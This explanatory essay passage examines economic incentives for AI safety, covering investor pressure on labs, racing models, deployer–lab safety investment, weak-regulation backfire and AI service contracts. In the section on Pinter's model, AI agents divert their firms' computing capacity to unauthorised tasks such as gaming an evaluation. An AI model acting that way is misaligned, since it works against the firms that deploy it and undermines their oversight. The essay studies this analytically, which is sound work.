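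Their explanation starts from the fact that a few companies produce most of the profits in venture capital. Suppose a fund puts 1 into each of 20 startups. If all of them play safe and return 1.5, the fund gets 30. If all of them gamble, 19 fail and one returns 40, so the fund gets 40. The fund prefers the gamble, but each founder has only one company and would have a 95% chance of ending up with nothing.

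Investors therefore have to persuade founders to take risks they would rather avoid. Broughman and Wansley describe an implicit bargain in which the founder pursues a high-risk strategy and the investor looks after her. If the company grows, she can sell some shares early. If it struggles, she keeps her job. If it fails, she gets a soft landing, such as a larger company buying the startup mainly to hire its staff.

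The small-lab example shows why early share sales matter. Suppose a founder owns half the lab and has savings of 1, and suppose every doubling of her wealth adds the same amount to her wellbeing, a standard way to model risk aversion. The cautious plan leaves her with 31. The fast plan leaves her with 41 nine times in ten and 1 otherwise, which she values as much as a certain 28.3, so she chooses caution. Now a venture capitalist buys a twelfth of the lab from her for 5. The cautious plan still leaves her with 31, but the fast plan now leaves her with 39.3 or 6, which she values as much as a certain 32.6. She switches to the fast plan, and the shares that the investor bought for 5 are worth 6 on average. Neither of them pays for the harm to others. As Broughman and Wansley put it, society "may be stuck bearing unbargained-for risks".

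Their theory is about startups in general and only partly fits AI labs. Anthropic's founders have kept majority control, and in March 2026 the company was arranging for employees to sell shares to investors, according to The News International's *AI rivalry*. Both facts match the founder-friendly pattern. But much of the money in frontier labs comes from strategic investors such as Google and Amazon, which are not choosing among dozens of small startups. The bargain also works by reducing a founder's fear of losing her own money. A founder who is cautious because she thinks her product could kill people would not become less cautious after selling a twelfth of the company.

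### Why investors might want safety anyway

The small lab's shareholders could lose only their shares under the fast plan. In practice, a reputation for carelessness could also drive away customers, even in years when nothing goes badly wrong. Shareholders prefer the fast plan to the cautious one only if success makes the lab worth more than 66.7. If customers' wariness of a fast-moving lab reduced that value from 80 by a sixth, shareholders would be indifferent between the plans.

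This matters most to labs that sell to businesses. Anthropic has said that business customers provide about 80% of its revenue, The News International reports. A bank that puts a model into its systems has a lot to lose if the model leaks data. But customers mainly punish failures they suffer themselves, and a bank might never learn that a lab had skimped on testing whether its model could help someone build biological weapons.

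Lawsuits give shareholders a reason to avoid harms that the lab could pay for and survive, but much less reason to avoid the disaster in the example. Shareholders would choose caution if a disaster cost them 120 on top of their shares, but limited liability prevents a court from collecting that amount from them. A lab in that position is judgment-proof, and remedies such as compulsory insurance belong in the discussion of liability.

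### Have investors changed a lab's safety decisions?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the company's bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance is a useful test because investors had a clear financial interest in ending it. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in late February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened the company with the loss of a $200 million contract and, effectively, a government blacklist. The blacklist was the larger threat because Hegseth said it would stop all government contractors from using Anthropic's technology anywhere in their businesses, though Anthropic disputed that he had the authority.

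Some investors tried to end the dispute. Reuters' *Anthropic investors push to de-escalate Pentagon clash over AI safeguards, sources say* describes talks between Amodei and major backers, including Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq also contacted Anthropic executives, and some investors approached people they knew in the Trump administration. Investors told the company that they supported it but wanted a solution, and some complained that Amodei had antagonised officials when he should have built good relations with them. But some also thought that backing down now would alienate employees and the consumers who had come to Anthropic because of his stance, so investors had commercial reasons both to seek a settlement and to want him to hold firm.

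The investors did little in public. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth. Other backers kept quiet, but one told Albergotti that speaking up might make matters worse, and another said Anthropic had asked them to say nothing, so their silence is weak evidence of disagreement. An industry group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia did write a letter expressing concern about the threatened designation, without naming Anthropic.

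Anthropic went to court instead of dropping its bans. By September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said 90% of its classified AI work had moved away from the company (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). In October Anthropic asked a full appeals court to reconsider a 2–1 ruling on the designation (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

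The lab kept its safeguards even though investors pressed for a settlement. This suggests that investors could not dictate the decision, but it's a single case, at a company whose founders control the vote. The dispute also concerned a public rule about how customers may use a model, which investors could see and object to. They cannot do the same with a decision to shorten a test.

Investors can also influence a lab without holding votes. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had no vote on the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed him. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within days. The episode showed that an investor could help reverse a board's decision about who ran a lab, though it is less clear that the decision was about safety.

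A lab's need for more money also gives investors influence. Before Anthropic listed its shares, its ability to sell more of them depended on growing business revenue. A lab in that position has reason to avoid a costly delay even if no investor mentions it. This influence is hard to document because there is no request to report. None of these episodes shows an investor persuading a lab to test for longer or to postpone a release.

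### A pause that depends on competitors

A rival can make caution less profitable for shareholders who would otherwise choose it. Suppose the small lab has a competitor that will move fast whatever the lab does, and that will take a third of the lab's value if the lab is cautious. The cautious plan is now worth 40. Shareholders would then accept the fast plan with up to a 50% chance of disaster, compared with 25% without the competitor.

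Anthropic cited competition as a reason for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. As Duffy and Eadicicco explain, the earlier policy required the company to pause training more powerful models if their capabilities outstripped its ability to control them. The new policy removed that requirement. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

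Anthropic argued that if responsible developers paused while careless ones continued, the result could be "a world that is less safe". It had hoped other companies would copy its original policy. It now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the industry. Its new safety plans are public goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and it will grade its own progress toward them. Anthropic changed the policy in the same week as Hegseth's ultimatum, but Duffy and Eadicicco say it is unclear whether the two were connected.

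Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a lab whose rivals will carry on even if it pauses, but every lab can make the same argument. If two labs are level and each promises to pause only when it has a clear lead, neither will pause, even if each would prefer that both paused. Outsiders would also struggle to verify the promise, because the size of a lead depends on unreleased models. Whether rivals would carry on is the main question in two economic models from autumn 2026.

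### Prizes and shared hazard

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which three labs race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but faster progress leaves less time for safety research, which raises the chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three.

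The model turns on how much danger a lab must avoid before it will accept another month of delay. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). A racing lab accepts the month only if the delay reduces H by at least

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π.

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the formula gives about 8.3%. If a single rule set the pace for all three labs, a reduction of only 0.25% would be enough, because a shared delay would not change who won.

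This gap arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its speed creates, since the other two bear the rest, and because each gains from taking the prize from the others, which is worth nothing to the industry as a whole. Racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the three labs together, they finish in 69 months with a 6% chance.

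These percentages depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the prize accounts for less of the gap.

Requiring labs to spend more on safety helps in this model, but labs respond by speeding up.

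| Computing power each lab must spend on safety | Share that racing labs spend on capability | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The same thing happens if safety research becomes more productive. Suppose each month of it yields 25% more knowledge. If the labs kept to their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But a month of delay now prevents less harm, so they speed up, and the chance falls only to 66%. Speeding up cancels about a quarter of the gain. For the larger improvements Gan tried, it cancelled between 26% and 34%. Since most of the benefit remains, the result supports combining safety research with limits on speed rather than opposing the research.

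Labs would probably speed up less than the model predicts. In the model, labs earn nothing from customers during the race, so they lose nothing by moving computing power from customers to research. In the last row of the table, labs use all their computing power for safety and capability research and leave none for customers, which a lab with Anthropic's expenses could not sustain for a month.

In this model, a lab that slows down alone reduces the risk, but much less than a common rule would. If one lab cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the one a common rule would bring. This partly supports Anthropic's reasoning in February, since most of the danger remains when one lab pauses, but it does not support the stronger claim that a pause would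 make things worse.

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits but did not agree to limit their speed. In the model, the accord could reduce risk by increasing safety work, but it would not slow the race, because each lab would gain as much as before from getting ahead.

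In the model, an investor who owned equal shares of all three labs would want the pace that the common rule sets, because she would not care which of them won the prize and would count all the hazard to their value. Gan does not discuss this implication. Index funds that hold several AI developers are in roughly this position, but they would have to influence all the developers at once, and competition authorities may object to shareholders who coordinate rivals.

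### When rivals slow down without a government

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one pace and keeps to it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than the firms can advance. Whenever the more capable firm is beyond the threshold, the firms risk a disaster that would permanently end both their profits.

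The outcome depends on how high the risk is compared with the growth that a firm gives up by slowing down. Let g be the speed of the safety threshold as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard, and find two cutoffs:

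- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its plan alone, and the firms cannot sustain a safe pace from a level start.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

The cutoffs differ because a firm loses less when both firms slow down than when it slows down alone. In either case it gives up the growth from its own progress, but it avoids the damage from its rival's progress only if the rival slows down too.

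In one numerical example, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them. If the firms start level at the threshold, each gets 0.40 per unit of its current profit when both keep pace with safety and about 0.34 when both race. But racing is still the best response to a rival that always races. A firm in this position needs a new incentive less than it needs a reason to believe that its rival will slow down too.

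In the equilibrium with pacing, two firms that are level and not too far beyond the threshold both pause until safety catches up. Under Anthropic's policy, by contrast, a lab pauses only when it has a significant lead, so it would keep going when level. If safety is too far behind, even a leader that follows the pacing strategy will race forever, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and would not remove the danger soon enough.

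Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it makes labs race faster in Gan's. Labs in Gan's model benefit from safety knowledge at any speed, so more of it makes racing less dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can avoid the danger entirely by staying at the threshold, so they can safely grow more quickly when the threshold rises faster. Which model is closer to the truth depends on whether safety research makes advanced AI somewhat less dangerous or makes it safe up to some identifiable level, and nobody has established which it does.

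Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that hides its progress until it releases a model can build a lead before its rival is able to respond. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if the delay between building a model and revealing it is short enough. They suggest that embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to a lab, could shorten this delay.

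### How people behave in a simulated race

Both models assume that labs calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do by having 338 online participants play a racing game in pairs. Each player acted as a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending with each extra round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, which were shared if the players tied.

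A player who won or tied risked losing everything, and the risk grew with the proportion of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a race of average length, two players who always chose safe development would get 59 points each, while two who always chose unsafe development would expect about 61, 27 or 7 points each, depending on the maximum risk. Both players in the two riskier groups had a lot to gain from staying safe together, but participants often chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk was 90%.

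Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% did not play significantly more safely than those facing 60%, and players' general attitudes to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The findings about rivalry deserve less confidence because they come from exploratory analysis done afterwards.

The clearest of these findings is that people copied their rivals. When a player was level with their rival and had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made an unsafe choice as if the rival had made a safe one. People whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

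The effect of falling behind, which gives the study its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. Being behind did not have the same effect on players who had just made an unsafe choice. The experiment is therefore better evidence that unsafe choices spread between rivals than that they start with the player who is behind.

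The game also leaves out the risk to others, which matters most in the example of the small lab. Unsafe players endangered only their own winnings. People might be more careful if their choices could hurt others, or less careful if somebody else bore the loss. Members of the public playing for points for a few minutes are a poor substitute for executives with boards, lawyers and years to think.

### Subsidising one lab's computing power

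Strategic investors that sell labs their computing power can set its price, which other shareholders cannot do. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how this price affects safety. In the model, rival labs buy computing power and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. The seller cannot control how a lab divides what it buys, so this is another case of moral hazard.

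A lower price lets labs buy more of both, and the effect on safety depends on how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. The odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to

X_s^α · X_p^(−θβ),

where X_s and X_p are the computing power a lab spends on safety and on performance. The exponents α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to computing power, and θ measures how much extra performance undermines safety. (These symbols have different meanings from those in Fudenberg and Koh's model.) Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a lab doubles its spending on both. If θ is 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by about 19%. If θ is 2, they fall by about 29%. Between identical labs, dearer computing power therefore improves safety only when θ is greater than α/β.

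A subsidy to a single lab can work better. If the subsidy is large enough, rivals can hardly compete, so the lab no longer needs to put most of its resources into performance and can maintain a very high level of safety. A small subsidy can have the opposite effect. It gives the lab more computing power while the race is still close, so the lab spends much of that power on performance, and its rivals may cut back on safety to keep up.

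Subsidising the more careful lab does not reliably reduce the risk of disaster. It is safer when that lab thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. When the labs' views differ only modestly, the same subsidy often makes a disaster more likely. Subsidising the less careful lab can even be safer, because it eases the pressure on that lab to cut corners, while the careful lab is less inclined to cut them anyway.

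The researchers found these results by solving the model for many sets of numbers, and did not prove them in general. The benefit of a very large subsidy also depends on the assumption that labs want performance only to win. A lab that earned more from every improvement would keep spending on performance after its rivals dropped out. The subsidy would also leave one company with little competition, and the model does not count the resulting loss to customers. A cloud company that gives moderate discounts to several labs gets none of the benefit of a decisive lead, and if safety becomes much harder as models improve, its discounts make a disaster more likely.

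## How labs and deploying firms divide safety work between them

A lab and the firms that deploy its model can both make the product safer. If a travel agency puts a chatbot on its website, the lab can train the model not to give legal advice about cancelled bookings, and the agency can train it further on its own customers' questions. Each would rather the other paid for the safety work. This problem does not arise in the earlier two-link example, which assumes that the lab does no safety work.

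Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, sets out a model in which both can invest. It has one lab and several competing firms, and events happen in this order:

1. The lab decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each firm bargains with the lab over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

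Everyone looks ahead, so the lab chooses its training with the later fees in mind.

### What safety training is worth to a firm

Tsoy measures safety training by the amount of data it uses. A firm's cost of producing one unit of output is

a + b/(effective safety data)^β.

The term a is what a unit would cost with a perfectly trained model, including any safety costs that more data cannot remove. The term b is the extra cost of accidents, such as fines and lost reputation, when the model has only its baseline safety training. The exponent β measures how quickly more data reduces that extra cost. Doubling the data halves it if β is 1 and cuts it by about 29% if β is 0.5.

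A firm's own data count in full because they come from its own tasks. The lab's data are less relevant to any particular firm, so n units of them count as only n^ρ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 2,500 units of the lab's data help a firm as much as 50 units of its own. But the lab's data help every firm at once, unlike a firm's own data, which help only that firm.

A hypothetical example shows how labs and firms respond to each other. Suppose there are ten firms, ρ is 0.5 and β is 1. A unit of data costs a firm 1 and the lab 0.1. Accidents are expensive enough that each firm wants 100 units of effective data, beyond which another unit would cost more than it saved. Each firm counts the lab's contribution towards its target. If the lab's data are worth 25 units to each firm, the firm adds 75, and if they are worth 50, it adds 50, so the product is equally safe in both cases.

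### Why the lab may do too little

A safer model saves firms money, so they will pay more for it. This gives the lab a reason to invest in safety even if accidents cost it nothing directly. But the lab shares the benefit with these firms when they bargain over the fee.

Suppose the lab and each firm split the gains equally and the fee is a fixed subscription. The lab does best to collect 625 units of data, which cost 62.5 and are worth 25 to each firm. Collecting 2,500 units would cost another 187.5 and save the ten firms another 250 in total. This would leave the industry 62.5 better off, but the lab would recover only half of the firms' extra savings, or 125, through higher fees, so it stops at 625. The firms would gain by jointly paying the lab to collect more, but each negotiates separately, after the lab has chosen how much to collect.

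In this example the lab's choice wastes money without making the product any less safe, because the firms make up the difference. That changes when the lab has many customers. If thirty firms shared a market of the same size, each would sell less and want less safety data. The lab would supply all the data itself, worth about 68 to each firm, and the firms would add nothing. The best level for the market, counting buyers' gains as well as companies' profits, would be about 80. (These figures assume that the firms' products are moderately close substitutes, at 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1.)

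AI companies often charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, but Tsoy finds that subscriptions lead labs to invest more in safety. A token fee raises a firm's cost for every sale, so the firm loses business to its rivals. With ten firms, each dollar the lab collected this way would cost a firm about $1.23. The lab would therefore gain less from making the firms better off and would collect about 413 units of data instead of 625.

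### Why competing firms spend more than suits their industry

Competition pushes the firms' target above the level they would choose together. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. This gives each firm a reason to invest, but when they all do, none gains an advantage and each has still paid for the investment. In the ten-firm example, the industry's joint profit would be highest with 50 units of effective data instead of 100, and the lab would supply all 50.

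However, buyers also benefit when firms' costs fall, because prices fall too. Including buyers' gains raises the best target from 50 to about 97, so the ten firms overspend by only about 3%. Two firms would spend about 13% less than is best for the market. Competition on safety is therefore mostly bad for the firms, and Tsoy's result does not show that they make their products too safe for the public. Even the measure that includes buyers' gains leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers.

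### How far the model applies

Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, which become steadily less common as training data increase. It does not cover catastrophes. Limited liability would weaken firms' incentive to prevent them, and there is no long record of them to use in estimating β.

The main version also assumes that the firms bear all the costs of accidents, while the lab faces no liability or damage to its reputation. In an extension, a regulator moves some of the firms' liability to the lab. Safety and profits stay the same because the lab charges higher fees. Adding new liability can increase safety spending, or reduce it by making the whole business less profitable.

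The model assumes that firms know how much a lab has invested when they agree its fee. This is the most doubtful assumption for a real lab, because most of that work is hidden from firms. If firms knew nothing about the investment, the lab could not charge more for investing more, and in the model it would do no extra safety work. Fees alone will therefore probably motivate less safety work than Tsoy predicts, unless firms can check what they are buying.

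### How a weak safety rule can lower safety

A government might try to fill the gap by setting a minimum level of safety. In Tsoy's model, such a rule never makes products less safe. If the ten firms already reach 100 and the law requires 80, nothing changes. If it requires 120, they add the difference and the lab does not cut back. Requiring the lab to collect 2,500 units would let the firms spend less, keeping the product as safe as before at a lower total cost. Very strict rules could still drive the lab out of the market or lead firms not to use AI.

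Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) reach a different conclusion in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their model, a lab improves a product's performance and safety, and then a deploying firm improves them further. The two share the revenue in fixed proportions. Each pays for its own improvements, and the cost of an improvement rises with the square of its size.

In the model's simplest case, the lab and the firm each get half of the revenue, and one unit of safety brings in as much revenue as one unit of performance. Solving the equations for this case gives the outcomes below.

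| Rule | Safety added by lab | Safety added by firm | Final safety | Lab's profit | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Firm's product must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| Firm's product must reach 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.488 | 0.128 |
| Lab must reach 0.5 and firm's product 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

Without regulation, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. A rule requiring only 0.4 guarantees that the firm will bring the product up to 0.4 whatever the lab does. The lab then stops its safety work, because stopping saves the whole cost of that work and loses only a little revenue. The firm does just enough to comply, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. In this case the rule backfires at any level from 0.375 up to 0.5. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule backfires whenever costs have this quadratic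 form and the unregulated market would support some investment in both safety and performance.

The last row of the table shows the pair of rules that gave the highest combined profit in the simulations. Without a rule, the lab and the firm each pay the full cost of their safety work but get only half the revenue it brings in, so both do too little. Binding rules on both assure each that the other will do its share. A rule on the lab alone does not backfire.

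### Why the two models disagree

One difference between the models is how the firm responds when the lab does less safety work. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated firm adds 0.25 whatever the lab does, so any cut by the lab makes the final product less safe and reduces the lab's revenue. The rule makes the firm fill the gap, which removes the lab's reason to invest. In Tsoy's model, the firm fills the gap even without a rule, to meet its own safety target. A rule below that target doesn't change the firm's behaviour, so it gives the lab no new opportunity to leave work to the firm.

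The models also differ in how the lab gets paid. With a fixed share of revenue, the lab loses nothing when the firm has to spend more on safety. In Tsoy's model, the lab negotiates its fee after investing, and the firm will pay less for an AI model that leaves it with more safety work.

Either of Tsoy's assumptions is enough to keep a weak rule from backfiring. If firms always top up safety work to a target above the legal minimum, the rule has no effect, however they pay the lab. If the lab receives a share of the firm's gain after safety costs, it cannot profit by forcing the firm to do more safety work than the firm would choose, because the extra work shrinks the gain they share. Competition raises the firms' target, but a single firm with its own target would also top up.

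Laufer and colleagues tested whether bargaining would solve the problem. They simulated 49,686 games in which the lab and firm chose the revenue split that was best for them jointly, using three definitions of "best". Some rules still backfired under all three. This doesn't contradict Tsoy, because the lab and firm in Laufer's games agree on the split before the lab invests, so the lab can then cut its safety work without receiving a smaller share.

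Real sales fall somewhere between these two models. A small firm that pays a published price per token gets no discount for adding its own safeguards, as in Laufer and colleagues' model. A large customer that tests each new AI model before renewing its contract can bargain more like the firms in Tsoy's model. A weak rule aimed only at deploying firms is therefore riskier where most of them are small customers, particularly if they cannot tell how much safety work the lab has left for them.

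### Checking that everyone needs and nobody buys

Firms also have to check whether a model's work is right before they can improve it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this checking will become the main limit on what the economy gains from AI. The cost of having AI do a task keeps falling as computing power gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time and expertise. They point out that the first popular uses of AI, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, produced output people could judge in seconds.

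Firms that use the same model could share much of this checking, which creates a free-rider problem. Suppose ten law firms use one model to draft contracts. A thorough test of its mistakes would cost 60 and save each firm 10, or 100 in total, but no firm will pay 60 to save 10. The lab could run the test and charge for the improvement, but if it captured only half of the benefit, it would receive 50 and lose money. Nobody would then run the test, even though it would save the firms more than it costs. The firms could solve this by sharing the cost, but each would still save money by staying out if it expected to learn the results anyway.

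Catalini and colleagues argue that competition will make it profitable for a firm to use AI agents whose work nobody has checked, because the firm keeps the gains while people outside it bear much of the risk. Their remedies include publicly supported tools and data for checking AI, and liability for the rarest and largest harms. They doubt that firms can solve the problem by having one AI system check another, since both may miss the same mistakes.

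Their argument and Tsoy's fit different kinds of error. A travel agency soon hears from customers who followed bad advice, so it has reason to prevent such advice. A law firm may check its contracts too little, even without a free-rider problem, if faults come to light only years later in court. Catalini and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that errors that surface late will spread, assuming human checking does not get much faster.

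### When AI agents pursue unauthorised tasks

An AI agent may also use a firm's resources for something other than the firm's work. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) asks whether market prices would limit this. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements writing in a personal capacity, models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents. An agent values both the firm's profit and a score from an unauthorised task, such as gaming an evaluation. The firm knows this but cannot control how the agent divides its capacity.

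The agent diverts capacity until the last unit is worth as much to it in either use:

m × (extra profit from useful work) = ψ/(b₀ + b).

Here b is the capacity the agent diverts, while ψ and b₀ determine how much it values the unauthorised score. The term m is the share of profit that firms expect to keep after allowing for the chance of a loss that hits the whole economy. Suppose ψ is 100, b₀ is 5 and another unit of useful work adds 10 to profit. If there is no chance of such a loss, m is 1 and the agent diverts 5 units.

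Prices discourage diversion because labour and useful AI work complement each other. When agents throughout the economy do less useful work, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, so an agent that cares about profit has more reason to do it. But diversion also makes a common loss more likely, which reduces profit without reducing the agent's unauthorised score. With a 20% chance of losing half of all income, m falls to 0.9 and diversion rises from 5 units to about 6.1. If lower wages then raised the extra profit from useful work from 10 to 11, diversion would fall back to about 5.1.

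When the risk of a common loss rises sharply with diversion, the economy can settle into either of two patterns. In one, agents divert little, the risk is low and useful work pays well. In the other, agents divert a lot, and the resulting risk makes useful work less attractive, which keeps diversion high. No single firm can move the economy out of the bad pattern, because each is too small to affect the overall risk.

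Pinter finds that if every firm spends more on checking its agents, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable. This partly offsets the benefit of checking, so people may not be better off overall. A small coordinated shift of spending from new AI capacity to checking can help, because it reduces diversion and the common risk without reducing useful production.

Market discipline in this model works only on an agent that wants its firm to make money. An agent that cared only about its unauthorised score would ignore wages and profits, so prices cannot replace training and supervision.

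There is little evidence on how much capacity AI agents would divert. Pinter asked frontier language models to suggest plausible values for the model, and all twelve of their central estimates led to a single outcome, with relatively little diversion. A less favourable combination of values, which Pinter built from the range in one response, allowed three outcomes. These guesses are a poor substitute for measurements, and Pinter suggests collecting data on how much capacity agents actually divert.

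### Paying for tokens or for results

A firm that buys AI work as a service can try to improve the work by changing how it pays. Paying by the token rewards the provider for long answers, including useless ones. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, add that a provider paid this way may secretly use a cheaper, less capable model and keep the savings.

One proposal is to pay the provider a share of the value of its results. The provider then chooses which model to use and how many tokens to spend on each task. Additional tokens improve the results, but with diminishing returns. A provider with a small share uses the cheaper model. Above a certain share, it switches to the better model because the extra earnings cover the higher cost.

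To see whether this would work with real models, Sreenivas and Larson measured how the accuracy of six small models rose with the number of tokens on a mathematics test and a test covering many subjects. They then had a learning algorithm act as the provider and find by trial and error which model to use at each share. For two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.2 on the mathematics test, the theory predicted a switch at a share of 37%, and the algorithm switched at 41%. Across the pairs of models on this test, the predicted and learned switching points were typically within 10–15% of each other.

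Measurements for the Llama pair show why a client might pay more than the minimum. If the client is content with the smaller model, its best offer is a share of about 14%, which yields an accuracy of about 43%. A share of 37% leads the provider to switch to the larger model, which raises accuracy to about 70%. After paying the provider, the client keeps value equal to about 45 points of accuracy at the higher share, compared with 37 points at the lower one.

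The test supports the theory's account of how a provider would respond, but it is weak evidence of what real contracts would achieve. The researchers chose the costs themselves, mostly to produce a switch, and derived their predictions from the same sets of questions. They also assumed that checking answers was free, which is reasonable for mathematics problems with known solutions, but a deploying firm that wants to pay for safety usually has no known answers to check against.

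### Contracts that either side can leave

Customers can also usually cancel AI services whenever they like. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this can stop payment by results from working. Suppose a client pays for each successful task and leaves after the first success, as it might if it wanted a single difficult bug fixed. The provider receives one payment whether it uses a good model or keeps trying with a cheap one, so it prefers whichever model costs less per success.

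Velasevic and colleagues use public results for two Claude models on a set of software problems to illustrate how a provider that had promised Claude Opus 4.1 would gain by secretly using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus solved 61% of the problems and Sonnet solved 50%, but Opus cost about 3.4 times as much to run, so Sonnet was about 64% cheaper per solved problem.

Paying only if every task succeeds has the opposite weakness. A client who leaves after the first failure never owes anything, so the provider has no reason to pay for the better model.

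Their solution is for the client to pay the provider a fixed sum at the end if the record of successes and failures fits the promised model at least as well as the cheaper one. If the promised model succeeds 61% of the time and the cheaper one 50%, the provider would collect if at least about 56% of its tasks had succeeded. The sum must make honesty worthwhile no matter when the client might leave. They calculate it using the client's exit rule that lets the provider save the most by cheating, relative to how visible the cheating is in the results.

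That can be expensive for the same reason that rare accidents made safety bonuses expensive. In a contract for a single task, with costs of 27.03 for Opus and 8.05 for Sonnet, the payment would have to be 18.98/0.11, or about 173, more than six times the cost of running Opus. A longer record makes cheating easier to detect but also gives the provider more tasks on which to save money.

Velasevic and colleagues designed a contract to stop a provider from substituting an older Sonnet for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it also deterred substitution of any other Claude model on the leaderboard they used. They warn that a contract designed to deter one substitute can fail to deter another that is both less accurate and more expensive. Their calculations use benchmark results rather than the behaviour of actual providers, and assume the client is powerful enough to set the terms. The contract also requires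 knowing the success rates of both models, although a simpler version requires only a promised level of service.

Both proposals reward only measured success. A coding service paid for each program that passed its tests, for example, would have reason to neglect security flaws that the tests missed.

### What contracts and the law require

Labs' existing contracts deal with safety mainly by restricting what customers may do. A usage policy lists forbidden uses and makes compliance a condition of access. Anthropic, for example, bans autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Labs' standard terms also commonly include indemnities, which are promises by one side to cover certain legal losses of the other. Labs have mostly offered these for copyright claims over a model's output, not for harm from a bad answer, so deploying firms tend to bear the cost of ordinary accidents, as they do in Tsoy's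 main model. Where business customers have a right to audit a lab, the audit usually covers how the lab handles personal data, so they learn little about how it tests its models.

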